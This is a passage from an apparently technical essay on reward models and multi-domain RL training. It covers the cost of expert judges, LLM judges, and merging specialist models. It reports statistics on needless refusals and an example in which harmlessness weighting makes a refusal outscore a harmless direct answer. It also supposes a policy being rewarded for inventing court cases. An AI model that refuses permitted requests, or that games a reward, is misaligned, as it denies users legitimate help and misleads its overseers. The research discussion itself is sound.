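JudgmentBench's lawyers spent about 242 hours on their judgements, excluding 56 that took more than half an hour each. They averaged 4.8 minutes per judgement across both forms, so 10,000 judgements would take about 800 hours. The recruitment company Mercor pays an average of \$105 an hour for AI-training work and \$50 an hour for generalists, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. At these rates, 10,000 judgements would cost about \$84,000 from experts and \$40,000 from generalists.

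The form of the judgement affects the cost as much as the hourly rate does. At the median times, 10,000 comparisons by experts would cost about \$34,000, and 10,000 rubric scores about \$83,000. Both are probably underestimates, because a few slow judgements raise the average time above the median. The cost also depends on the field. Mercor's \$105 an hour is an average over all its AI-training jobs, and CBS found a psychiatry listing at up to \$350 an hour. At that top rate, the 10,000 rubric scores would cost about \$280,000. Asking three experts to judge every answer would triple any of these figures.

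A team could instead buy about 21,000 judgements from generalists for \$84,000. Extra votes correct random mistakes but reinforce shared ones. If 60% of generalists prefer a fluent answer that contains a dangerous error, the majority of a 17-person panel will prefer it about 80% of the time.

Large developers evidently think experts are worth paying for. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold reported for CNN in February 2026 that Mercor was paying experts more than \$1 million a day, and cited an estimate that the whole industry was worth at least \$17 billion. Software engineers were most in demand, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law. Mercor's experts write rubrics, consulting others in their field, and then use them to grade answers. An expense of \$84,000 is small for a company that buys on this scale but could be most of a small research group's budget.

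### Judge models in place of experts

The cheapest substitute is a language model that judges as if it were an expert. Early tests were discouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with the judge model's overall preference 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%; guessing would give 50%.

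Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, told models to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine as experts in those fields would. Four leading models matched the experts' labels 64–69% of the time on average. They reached 84–87% on one legal dataset but stayed below 50% on another, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another, even within a profession. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered each one's average accuracy.

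Those models are now old, and recent results are better. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts gave the same mark as a judge model 80.1% of the time. Newer models probably account for part of the improvement, but the task is also easier. The judge only has to decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion, not which treatment plan is better, and the criterion already contains much of the expert knowledge.

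High agreement can also be misleading when most criteria are met. On HealthBench, a judge that marked every criterion as met without reading anything would agree with the physicians 77% of the time. Judge models can share the weaknesses of lay judges. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 between medical experts and a judge model that saw a reference answer. The experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while judge models relied more on similar wording and often missed errors that depended on context.

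A team can also combine models with people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested several ways of labelling pairs against verified human preferences. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, a language model alone agreed with the verified label 75% of the time. Adding human curation raised agreement to 87%, and retrieving related examples for the model as well raised it to 93%. The people were not always experts in the mathematics and code they checked. A team using this approach could reserve experts for the cases that remain in doubt, if the model and the generalists can recognise them.

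### Signs that judges are out of their depth

Asking judges how sure they are may not help. When Shekar and colleagues asked people to guess whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer, they were right about half the time and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right. Agreement among judges is not enough either, because people who can't see an error may all prefer the same fluent answer.

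A more direct test is to plant errors. The team takes a correct answer, changes one dose, date or legal condition without changing the style, and counts how often judges prefer the original. Judges who choose the altered version about half the time can't see the error. Qualified judges need such checks too. The Polish study gave each expert 15 control items and removed one expert whose marks didn't fit with the others'. Yang and colleagues made the weaker answer longer, which shows whether judges mistake length for quality.

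The team can also have several experts independently judge a sample of the same answers. If the experts agree with one another much more than with the regular judges, the regular judges are missing something. If they disagree with one another as much as with the regular judges, the problem may be an ambiguous question or missing context. The team should hide who or what wrote each answer. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians rated GPT-3's answers lower than doctors' when they knew the source, but not significantly lower when they didn't.

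Judges also need a way to skip questions they aren't qualified to judge. JudgmentBench let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. On some tasks none did, while 22% skipped a summary of a credit agreement. A generalist who never skips a specialist question may not realise how much there is to know. If a judge praises an answer's clarity and detail in their written reasons but never questions a fact, they have probably not assessed its content.

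## One reward model for every domain, or several

A team with medical comparisons from doctors, legal comparisons from lawyers and other comparisons from general contractors can train one reward model on all of them or a separate model for each domain. With one model, comparisons from one domain can improve judgement in another, since noticing an unsupported claim is useful in both medicine and law. Separate models prevent a huge set of chat comparisons from outweighing a small set of legal ones, but each model has less training data, and the team needs a rule for choosing which model scores which prompt.

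### How each design computes a score

A standard reward model converts a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long list of numbers, $h(x,y)$, that represents their content. The score is a weighted sum of that list, with learned weights $u$:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

A reward model trained on pooled data uses the same weights for every domain. It can still apply different standards, as with the eulogies, if the prompt shows which one to use, because $h$ depends on the prompt as well as the answer.

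With one reward model per domain, the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r_{d(x)}(x,y)$, where $d(x)$ is the domain that a person or a classifier assigns to the prompt. The models can use different scales, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. The assignment is the weak point: if someone asks whether an employer may demand a blood test, the legal model will probably score the answers and may miss a mistake about the test.

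ArmoRM (2024), a reward model by Haoxiang Wang and colleagues, lies between these designs. It scores each answer on 19 qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and a small network called a gate turns the prompt into a weight for each quality. Leaving out a correction for length, the final score is

$$s(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

where $r_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $g_k(x)$ is its weight for this prompt. The weights add up to 1. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the gate gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 on a question about a drug dose, the first answer wins by 0.84 to 0.54. If it gives warmth a weight of 0.8 on a letter of condolence, the second wins by 0.82 to 0.42. But if none of the 19 scores responds to a wrong dose, no set of weights will detect one.

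The fourth design uses a judge model that writes criteria or a critique and then names the better of two answers. A developer can also put criteria or a reference answer into the judge's instructions, so moving to a new domain may require only new instructions. The judge is slower than a standard reward model, because comparing every pair in a GRPO group of 16 answers takes 120 written judgements instead of 16 quick scores.

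### Early results on both sides

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether one reward model could learn from two kinds of comparison. Human judges compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to someone planning a burglary is also the most harmful. A model trained on both kinds learned to judge both. The team also found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness was compatible with training for summarisation and Python coding.

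Meta faced the same conflict with Llama 2 (2023) and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The separation was only partial, because about a tenth of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness. This data helped the model choose between two safe answers.

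Helpfulness and safety apply to almost every request. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for four narrower domains: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They had ChatGPT answer each of 13,000 questions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. Each domain's reward model learned to score its own character's answer above the others. Because the prompts didn't name the domain, no single reward model could have matched all four sets of preferences.

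Reward models trained only on comparisons from their own domain chose correctly 77.9% of the time, averaged over the four domains. Training them first on general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness raised the average to 83.1%. So a team that wants separate reward models can still benefit from starting them all from a shared one.

As domain training went on, the reward model became less accurate on the general helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Cheng and colleagues reduced this drop by also training the model to predict the text of the preferred answers, which lowered domain accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, these domains differ mainly in tone. A model can recognise a talk-show host's joke without knowing anything about entertainment, so the experiment provides little evidence about medicine or law.

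### Judging legal answers

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,331 pairs of answers about Chinese law, with tasks ranging from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, and either fixed rules or a language model scored the answers. The researchers kept a pair only if a human annotator confirmed which answer was better. In a second check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with each other and with the automatic labels about 80% of the time.

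| Judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model tested | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, a large general model | 81.5 |
| Best existing fine-tuned reward model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on legal pairs to give a single score | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on legal pairs to write a judgement | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training, with a reference answer | 82.3 |

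Specialised training did not make Qwen3-8B better than the larger general models. Even its better version, trained on about 39,000 legal pairs, scored 2.6 points below Qwen3-235B and 7.9 below Claude. It matched GPT-4.1, an older general model.

Huang and colleagues conclude that general models mostly outperform fine-tuned reward models, but this result partly reflects size, since the best fine-tuned ones have only eight billion parameters. One of them, a Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for Qwen3-8B itself. Training on general preferences therefore seems to have helped with legal comparisons, but less than using a far larger model did.

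GPT-5.2, rather than lawyers, labeled the legal training data. It scored six answers to each question against a reference, and the best and worst became a pair. Most of the questions came from judicial exams. Better labels might produce a larger gain. Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker starting model, had more room to improve. It rose from 65.8% to 72.6% when trained on the same pairs to give a single score, although this form of training had made Qwen3-8B worse.

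Giving the judges a reference answer helped more than training did. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.6 points and Qwen3-14B's to 86.1%, almost level with Claude without one. Asking the judges to write their own criteria first was less reliable. GPT-4o gained 1.3 points, but Claude lost 0.9 and Kimi-K2.5 lost 8.8, perhaps because the criteria were too generic to help identify the legal issue. Knowing the law did not guarantee good judgement. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, chose correctly on 83.5% of the knowledge questions but only 54.8% of the drafting tasks.

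The benchmark probably overstates how much reference answers help, because its selection favoured tasks with fairly clear criteria and every question had to have a reference. On drafting tasks, giving GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5 a reference lowered their accuracy. Some legal work, such as advising a client whether to settle, has no reference answer.

### When general training data beats legal data

A different benchmark with the same name tests whether a judge can tell when the sources don't answer a legal question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with about ten passages from a legal handbook. In half the versions, they removed the passage containing the answer, and the preferred response was then to admit that the evidence was insufficient.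 Language models wrote and labelled the responses, and no lawyers checked the labels.

The researchers trained Ministral-8B on 940 of these legal pairs, on 1,600 general pairs that also tested the use of sources, or on both:

| Training data | Accuracy on legal pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3 |
| General pairs | 67.6 |
| Legal pairs | 61.9 |
| General and legal pairs | 66.0 |
| Legal pairs with balanced lengths | 81.8 |
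| General pairs and legal pairs with balanced lengths | 84.9 |

General pairs beat legal ones until the team corrected a flaw in the legal data. Preferred refusals were often shorter than the rejected unsupported answers, while preferred complete answers were often longer than the rejected incomplete ones, so length was a contradictory signal. The team rewrote refusals and rejected answers to make the lengths similar, and accuracy rose by about 20 points. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to recognise the wording of the rewritten refusals. Still, anyone who compared only the first four rows would have concluded that legal data was useless.

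The trained model also improved on American law, though unevenly. On yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, which it had almost always answered "yes" before training, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. On bar exam questions, which involve more complicated facts, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Here a specialised model did beat a larger general one. On the housing questions, the trained Ministral-8B scored 19.6 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B without this training, although the two tied on the bar exam. This doesn't contradict the Chinese results, because the general models were used differently. Huang and colleagues asked them to compare two answers in writing. Franzone and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to generate each answer and treated the more probable one as its choice. Qwen3.5-27B might have done much better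 if asked which answer the statute supported.

### Training specialists and merging them into one judge

Training one judge on several domains at once can cause interference, where learning one domain makes the judge worse at another. Let $L_e$ be the loss on domain $e$, and $g_e$ its gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises this loss fastest. One small training step on a mixture changes the loss by approximately

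$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\Big[\lambda_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d\neq e}\lambda_d\,(g_e\cdot g_d)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_d$ is the weight of domain $d$ in the mixture. The first term is progress from the domain's own data. The second is help or harm from the others. Take two equally weighted domains with $\lVert g_e\rVert^2 = 1$. If $g_e\cdot g_d$ is 0.4, the bracket rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and both domains benefit from sharing. If it is −0.4, the bracket shrinks to 0.3, and at −1.2 it becomes negative, so the step makes the judge worse at domain $e$.

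Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, found that training a judge in one domain can raise its accuracy in a second and lower it in a third. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write a critique of two answers and pick one. Training on mathematics comparisons raised its accuracy in mathematics from 86.6% to 96.4%. Without any code data, its accuracy on code also rose, from 86.8% to 91.6%, but on safety it fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. When the researchers added code and safety data, accuracy in those domains rose to 93.8% and 82.2%, while mathematics fell back to 92.6%. The judge trained on the mixture got about 17 more of the 447 mathematics comparisons wrong than the one trained on mathematics alone, but it was still well above its starting point.

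Their remedy has two stages. First, GRPO trains a separate specialist judge for each domain, with a reward for picking the right answer. Then a fresh copy of the original model becomes a student, which writes its own critiques of comparisons from all three domains. The specialist for that domain doesn't write anything. It calculates how probable it would have found each token that the student wrote, and the training signal for a token is

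$$a = \log q - \log p$$

where $q$ is the specialist's probability for the token and $p$ the student's. If the specialist gives a token 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the signal is +1.10 and the token becomes more probable. If the figures are 0.1 and 0.4, the signal is −1.39 and it becomes less probable. This is on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's probabilities on the student's own output. It gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward for the final verdict can't tell a sound critique from a lucky guess.

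The researchers tested the method on two base models with the same 74,000 comparisons. These are average accuracies (%) over 16 sets of comparisons in the three domains:

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Three specialists, each tested on its own domain | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| One judge trained on the mixture | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| One judge distilled from the specialists | 75.4 | 76.1 |

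The mixture kept about 80% of the specialists' improvement with the DeepSeek model but less than half with the Qwen model. The amount of improvement lost by pooling therefore depends on the starting model as well as the domains. The distilled judge came within two points of the Qwen specialists and slightly beat the DeepSeek ones, so a team can get most of the benefit of separate judges without running several or sorting prompts during policy training.

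However, the comparison favours distillation in two ways. The distilled judge needed three specialist training runs before its own, and the specialists were given written criteria for their domain when grading the student's critiques. Without those criteria, the distilled DeepSeek judge scored 1.7 points lower on a 12-set version of the test, so some of its lead over the mixture comes from the criteria rather than from training on each domain separately.

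Su and colleagues also reweighted the tokens used in distillation so that each domain counted equally. Critiques of mathematics were long and made up 63% of all tokens, while safety made up only 15%. Without the reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, but barely changed on mathematics.

Combining specialists in mathematics, code and safety gave no consistent advantage in creative writing, which neither judge had trained on. The judge trained on the mixture scored higher at picking the better of two texts (67.72% against 64.96%), but the distilled judge scored higher when it had to prefer the best text to every alternative (52.3% against 47.0%).

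### Domains missing from the training data

Users will always ask about something that the reward model's training data didn't cover, so a single reward model needs to judge unfamiliar domains reasonably well. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others. Most of their experiments used labels from a weaker model, but for comparison they also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the original labels. These are its accuracies (%) on three general collections of comparisons about helpfulness:

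| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

In each column, the model trained on the matching collection did best, by 4 to 12 points. Across two base models and six collections, three of them about harmlessness, a reward model trained on a different collection scored an average of 5.2 points lower than one trained on the target. All three collections in the table are intended to measure the same quality, but the preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings while people supplied the others. So when a reward model scores ten points lower on legal answers, the cause may be a different kind of judge or a different answer length rather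 than the legal subject matter.

The way a model computes its score also affects what carries over. A policy trained by direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model, because it contains an implicit one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the quantity that RLHF uses as its KL penalty. An answer scores highly if training has made the policy more likely to write it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which use the weighted sum $u\cdot h(x,y)$. They trained both kinds from the same six small language models on the same data:

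| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New general chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New mathematics from the same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

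Implicit models are more sensitive to wording than explicit ones. If training raises the probability of "The tenant owes nothing", the probability of "No payment is due", which means the same, may stay the same or even fall, because the two phrasings compete for probability. An explicit model can give both a high score if it represents them similarly. In one test, both kinds of model learned to rank answers that agreed with a statement above those that didn't, with perfect accuracy. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%.

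Yet after training on chat, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones at mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. After training on mathematics, both kinds were close to chance on chat and code. The explicit models scored almost perfectly on new mathematics problems, so a developer who tested them only on mathematics would not have seen that they failed elsewhere.

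These results support training a shared reward model on many domains, since a narrow one may not transfer at all. They also mean that an average over familiar domains doesn't show how well the model will perform on a new one. Testing that requires labelled pairs from the new domain, though a few hundred may be enough to reveal a large drop.

### Why accuracy doesn't settle which reward trains the better policy

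All these comparisons measure how often a reward model picks the right answer from a pair. A developer wants to know whether a policy trained on the model's scores will write better answers. For several reasons, a reward model that picks the right answer more often may not produce a better policy.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. Suppose one reward model scores four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Both rank every pair correctly, but under the original RLHF objective, a KL penalty of ordinary strength would outweigh the second model's small differences, so the policy would barely change. Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models separated answers more widely than implicit ones, and they cite earlier proofs that low variation in rewards slows training. GRPO restores the scale by dividing by the standard deviation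 of the rewards, but this also magnifies meaningless differences between equally good answers.

The pairs in a benchmark are also fixed, while a policy's answers change during training. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains an invented court case, and the reward model scores such answers very highly. The error barely affects the model's benchmark accuracy, but training makes these answers more common because they get the highest rewards. A slightly less accurate reward model without this weakness would produce a better policy.

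*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. The experiment trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models stopped at different points in their own training. Those reward models were 49% to 69% accurate at judging relevance and 64% to 77% accurate at judging factual accuracy. However, other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate, graded the policies, with no human evaluation. The result is therefore weak evidence that higher accuracy does harm, but it is a good reason to test the policy itself.

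On the legal benchmark, by contrast, accuracy was a good guide to usefulness. Huang and colleagues had a small model write four answers to each of 100 legal questions, then had ten judges each choose the best. Ranking the judges by benchmark accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by the scores of the answers they chose, with a correlation of 0.98. The best judge raised the average score from 51.0, for a single answer, to 54.3. But choosing among four answers doesn't change the model that writes them, so the judges didn't have to score the strange answers that thousands of training steps can produce.

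A team deciding between a shared reward model and several can use benchmark accuracy to rule out the weakest candidates. It then has to train a small policy against each remaining candidate, save copies at several points, and ask experts in each domain to compare the policies' answers without knowing which reward model was used. If the policy trained on the shared reward model loses only on legal questions, the team can give that model reference answers for those questions or train a separate reward model for law, without changing how other domains are scored.

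## Training one model on many domains: together, in turn, or apart and then merged

Once a team has a reward for every domain, such as an answer check for mathematics, unit tests for code and a reward model for conversation, one policy has to learn from all of them. An update that makes its proofs more reliable may make the letters it writes worse. The team can mix the domains in every batch, train on them one after another, or train a specialist model for each and then merge them. It also has to decide whether all domains should share the same optimiser settings.

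### Meta's argument for treating each task separately

An early and forceful case for tuning came from Meta. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, objected to the common practice of adding several reward models together with fixed weights and training on the sum. A weight of 90% on helpfulness and 10% on harmlessness, they point out, may suit ordinary questions but leads to risky answers to dangerous ones. Reversing the weights causes the opposite problem. Suppose someone asks how to kill the lights in a room. A direct answer scores 0.9 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0. With 90% of the weight on harmlessness, the refusal wins by 0.91 to 0.90. (Weights that change with the prompt, like those of ArmoRM's gate, can avoid this.)

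They also objected to using the same optimiser settings for every task. If a policy solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts, a group of four answers will include a correct one 19% of the time, and a group of 32 will include one 81% of the time. Conversation needs less of this search. They also wanted a looser KL limit for tasks with exact checks than for conversation.

Meta's method sorts prompts into five tasks: general chat, precise instructions, mathematics and code, keeping users engaged, and harmful requests. Each task has its own choice of reward model, pass-or-fail checks, KL limit and number of samples. An answer that fails any check earns 0. Otherwise its reward is

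$$R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big)$$

where $\bar y$ is a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference, so every reward model's scores end up between 0 and 1. In one version, the reward then shrinks as the policy moves away from the starting model, and reaches zero at the task's KL limit.

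An example in the paper's appendix shows why the checks matter. The task was to simplify an expression equal to −15. The reward model gave 4.75 to an answer that omitted the minus sign and 4.59 to a correct answer. With the correct answer as the reference, the wrong one would receive a reward of $\sigma(0.16)$, or 0.54, and the correct one 0.50, but the check cuts the wrong answer's reward to zero.

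Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B for 600 steps with several versions of this method. For comparison, they used PPO with one reward model fitted to all the preference data. These are some of the results (%):

| Test | Before | PPO | Meta's method, learning from good and bad answers | Meta's method, imitating the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 |
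| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Code (HumanEval), no examples in the prompt | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 |
| Code (HumanEval), four examples in the prompt | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 |
| Unsafe answers | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Needless refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The abstract gives a 7.4% improvement over PPO on AlpacaEval 2, which matches neither version in the table, where the leads are 1.1 and 18.4 points. PPO's collapse on code is the most dramatic result, but the PPO model still solved 66% of the problems when the prompt included four examples. It had probably stopped presenting code in the form the test requires, rather than lost the ability to program.

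When Xu and colleagues removed every check from the first version of their method and changed nothing else, its coding score without examples also collapsed, after about 180 steps. This is good evidence that the checks help, but little evidence about separate KL limits or sample numbers, because no experiment varied them alone. The PPO run also lacked the checks, so a shared procedure that included them might have done as well.

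The method also shares more across tasks than the argument for it suggests. The team used one reward model for chat, precise instructions, and mathematics and code, because they expected a single model trained on pooled data to work better than three separate ones. The final update also adds up the tasks' gradients with weights that the developer chooses in advance, so the method still relies on hand-set weights but applies them to gradients instead of rewards.

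### Putting different rewards on one scale

GRPO now does much of this rescaling without a reference answer. Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. If a reward model scores four letters of condolence 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.007 and the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0.

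The two prompts now have about the same influence on the policy, although two of the mathematics answers were wrong and the four letters may be equally good. If rewording a letter usually changes its score by 0.01, the update from the letters is mostly noise. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the difference in scale between the two prompts, but it has also hidden how little the letters' scores differed.

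Without the division, the mathematics advantages would be ±0.5 and the largest letter advantages ±0.01, so the letters would barely affect training. That small effect is appropriate if the differences in letter scores are noise, but not if the reward model expresses real differences in quality within a narrow range. If the reward model scored letters from 0 to 10, the letters could dominate training instead. A team that omits the division, as DeepSeek did for V3.2, has to put the rewards on comparable scales in some other way.

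Ties can also change the mixture, because a group whose answers all earn the same reward contributes no training signal. A fitted reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, so with the division nearly every chat prompt produces a full-sized update. Take a batch of 64 mathematics prompts and 64 chat prompts. If the policy answers half of the mathematics problems correctly on every attempt, only the other 32 mathematics groups contribute, and chat supplies two-thirds of the training signal even though the team set its share at half.

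Response length also affects how much weight each domain gets in training. Some recent versions of GRPO average the loss over all tokens in a batch, which gives a 2,000-token proof ten times the weight of a 200-token letter with the same advantage. Because prompt counts can therefore be misleading, a team has to measure how much each domain contributes to the updates to know its actual training mixture.

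### Five domains with checkable answers

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared training one model on a mixture of domains with training specialists and combining them. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 14 million examples. They then used GRPO to train one copy for each of five domains: mathematics, coding, science, following precise instructions, and using software tools. Each specialist trained for 400 steps, and another copy trained for 1,000 steps on a mixture of all five datasets. Every run used the same batch size and group size, but the mixed run scored each prompt with its own domain's reward, so the standard for a good answer still depended on the domain.

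The researchers combined the specialists in several ways. The simplest was to average their parameters. Another method, Ties-merging, discards small changes and resolves cases where specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions. On-policy distillation, which used each domain's specialist as the teacher for that domain, produced the highest average score.

The table below averages the tests in each domain (%), and gives each specialist's score in its own domain only:

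| Domain | Before | Specialist | Specialists distilled into one model | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.7 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Coding | 54.0 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 59.9 |
| Science | 24.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 30.4 |
| Precise instructions | 59.0 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
| Tool use | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

Across all nine tests, the distilled model averaged 61.6%, the mixed model 61.2% and the Ties-merged model 61.0%. Plain averaging managed only 53.7%.

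Mixed training took 10,051 hours of processor time, 58.3% of the 17,230 hours that the specialists and the distillation took together. It used less time because it needed only half as many steps as the five specialists combined, although each step took about 10 hours, against an average of 8 for the specialists. Mixed training took 64% of the time needed to train the specialists and combine them by Ties-merging, which requires no further training.

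Some domains clearly helped others. About a quarter of the prompts in the mixture were mathematics, so the mixed model had the equivalent of roughly 250 steps of mathematics training, compared with the mathematics specialist's 400, but it still scored three points higher. The mathematics specialist also beat the science specialist on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond, by 58.5% to 53.8%, perhaps because they require more calculation than knowledge. In coding, the mixed model scored two points lower than the specialist, though it had also trained on coding for far fewer steps.

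Tool use was different, because training on any one of the other four domains left its score between 49.6% and 50.6%, almost exactly where it started. Answers in those domains contain no tool calls or exchanges with a program. Yet the mixed model did slightly better at tool use than the specialist. The other domains seem to help only when the model is also trained on tool use, so a team can't rely on training in mathematics alone to improve tool use.

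An average can also hide losses on individual problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students, the mixed model was right more often than the mathematics specialist on 12 and less often on nine. Its success rate rose from 5% to 55% on one problem and fell from 81% to 58% on another.

The mixed model became worse at judging its own work. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning, without the final answer, and asked whether the reasoning was sufficient. Averaged over four tests, the starting model scored 83.3%, the distilled model 81.0% and the mixed model 58.1%. On precise instructions, it scored only 27.5%. Part of this may be a formatting problem, because the researchers counted a missing verdict as "insufficient", and most of the model's answers on that test were correct. Still, the result is a reason for caution for any team that wants the policy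 to grade its own answers, as DeepSeek-V4's does.

All five rewards were verifiable. Programs matched final answers, ran unit tests, checked instructions such as a word limit, or inspected the result of using a tool. The study did not score open-ended writing, such as a eulogy or an explanation, in training or in testing. It makes a good case for mixing domains that have reliable checks, but it does not show what happens when one of the rewards is based on preferences.

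### Mathematics and conversation

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined those two kinds of reward in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 8,500 mathematics problems checked for correctness and about 7,500 real chat prompts scored by a Skywork reward model. Each run made two passes through every dataset it used. The chat score averages a win rate, a creative writing score, and the score on a test that runs from −100 to 100, so it can be near zero.

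| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both mixed equally | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Separate training, then averaged parameters | 59.6 | 6.9 |

Each way of producing one model fell short of both specialists. Averaging parameters did worst, and almost wiped out the benefit of chat training.

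Cai and colleagues explain the sequential results through entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training usually lowers entropy, because the policy concentrates probability on the few continuations that lead to correct answers, while chat training usually raises it. A policy that starts chat training with low entropy produces less varied responses, so training finds fewer improvements. They therefore recommend starting with the domain that keeps the policy flexible, here chat.

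Their results with Llama-3.1-8B don't fit this advice. Training on mathematics and then chat gave a chat score of 31.0, slightly above the chat specialist's 29.2, but the reverse order gave −0.1 because the mathematics training erased nearly everything the chat training had taught. The best order evidently depends on the model, so a team can't simply copy it from another team's report.

Some of the apparent loss from training in turn also depended on how long each stage lasted. When the researchers doubled the chat stage on Qwen before moving to mathematics, the final model scored 61.6 in mathematics and 47.2 in chat, almost the same as the two specialists in the table, though a chat specialist with the longer training reached 50.7. Doubling the mathematics stage as well brought the chat score back down to 40.3.

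The evidence against mixing is also narrower than the average scores make it look. On Qwen, almost all of the gap in chat between the mixed model and the chat specialist came from AlpacaEval 2, where the mixed model won 26.2% of comparisons and the specialist 57.2%. The mixed model beat the specialist on WildBench, 47.1 to 44.7, and came within a point of it in creative writing. When Cai and colleagues added prompts with precise instructions to the mixture, the average chat score rose from 38.0 to 49.3, above the specialist's. The extra domain may have helped, or scores may vary a good deal from run to run. Either way, the score of 38.0 is weak evidence that mathematics and chat can't share a batch.

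### Removing the conflicting part of an update

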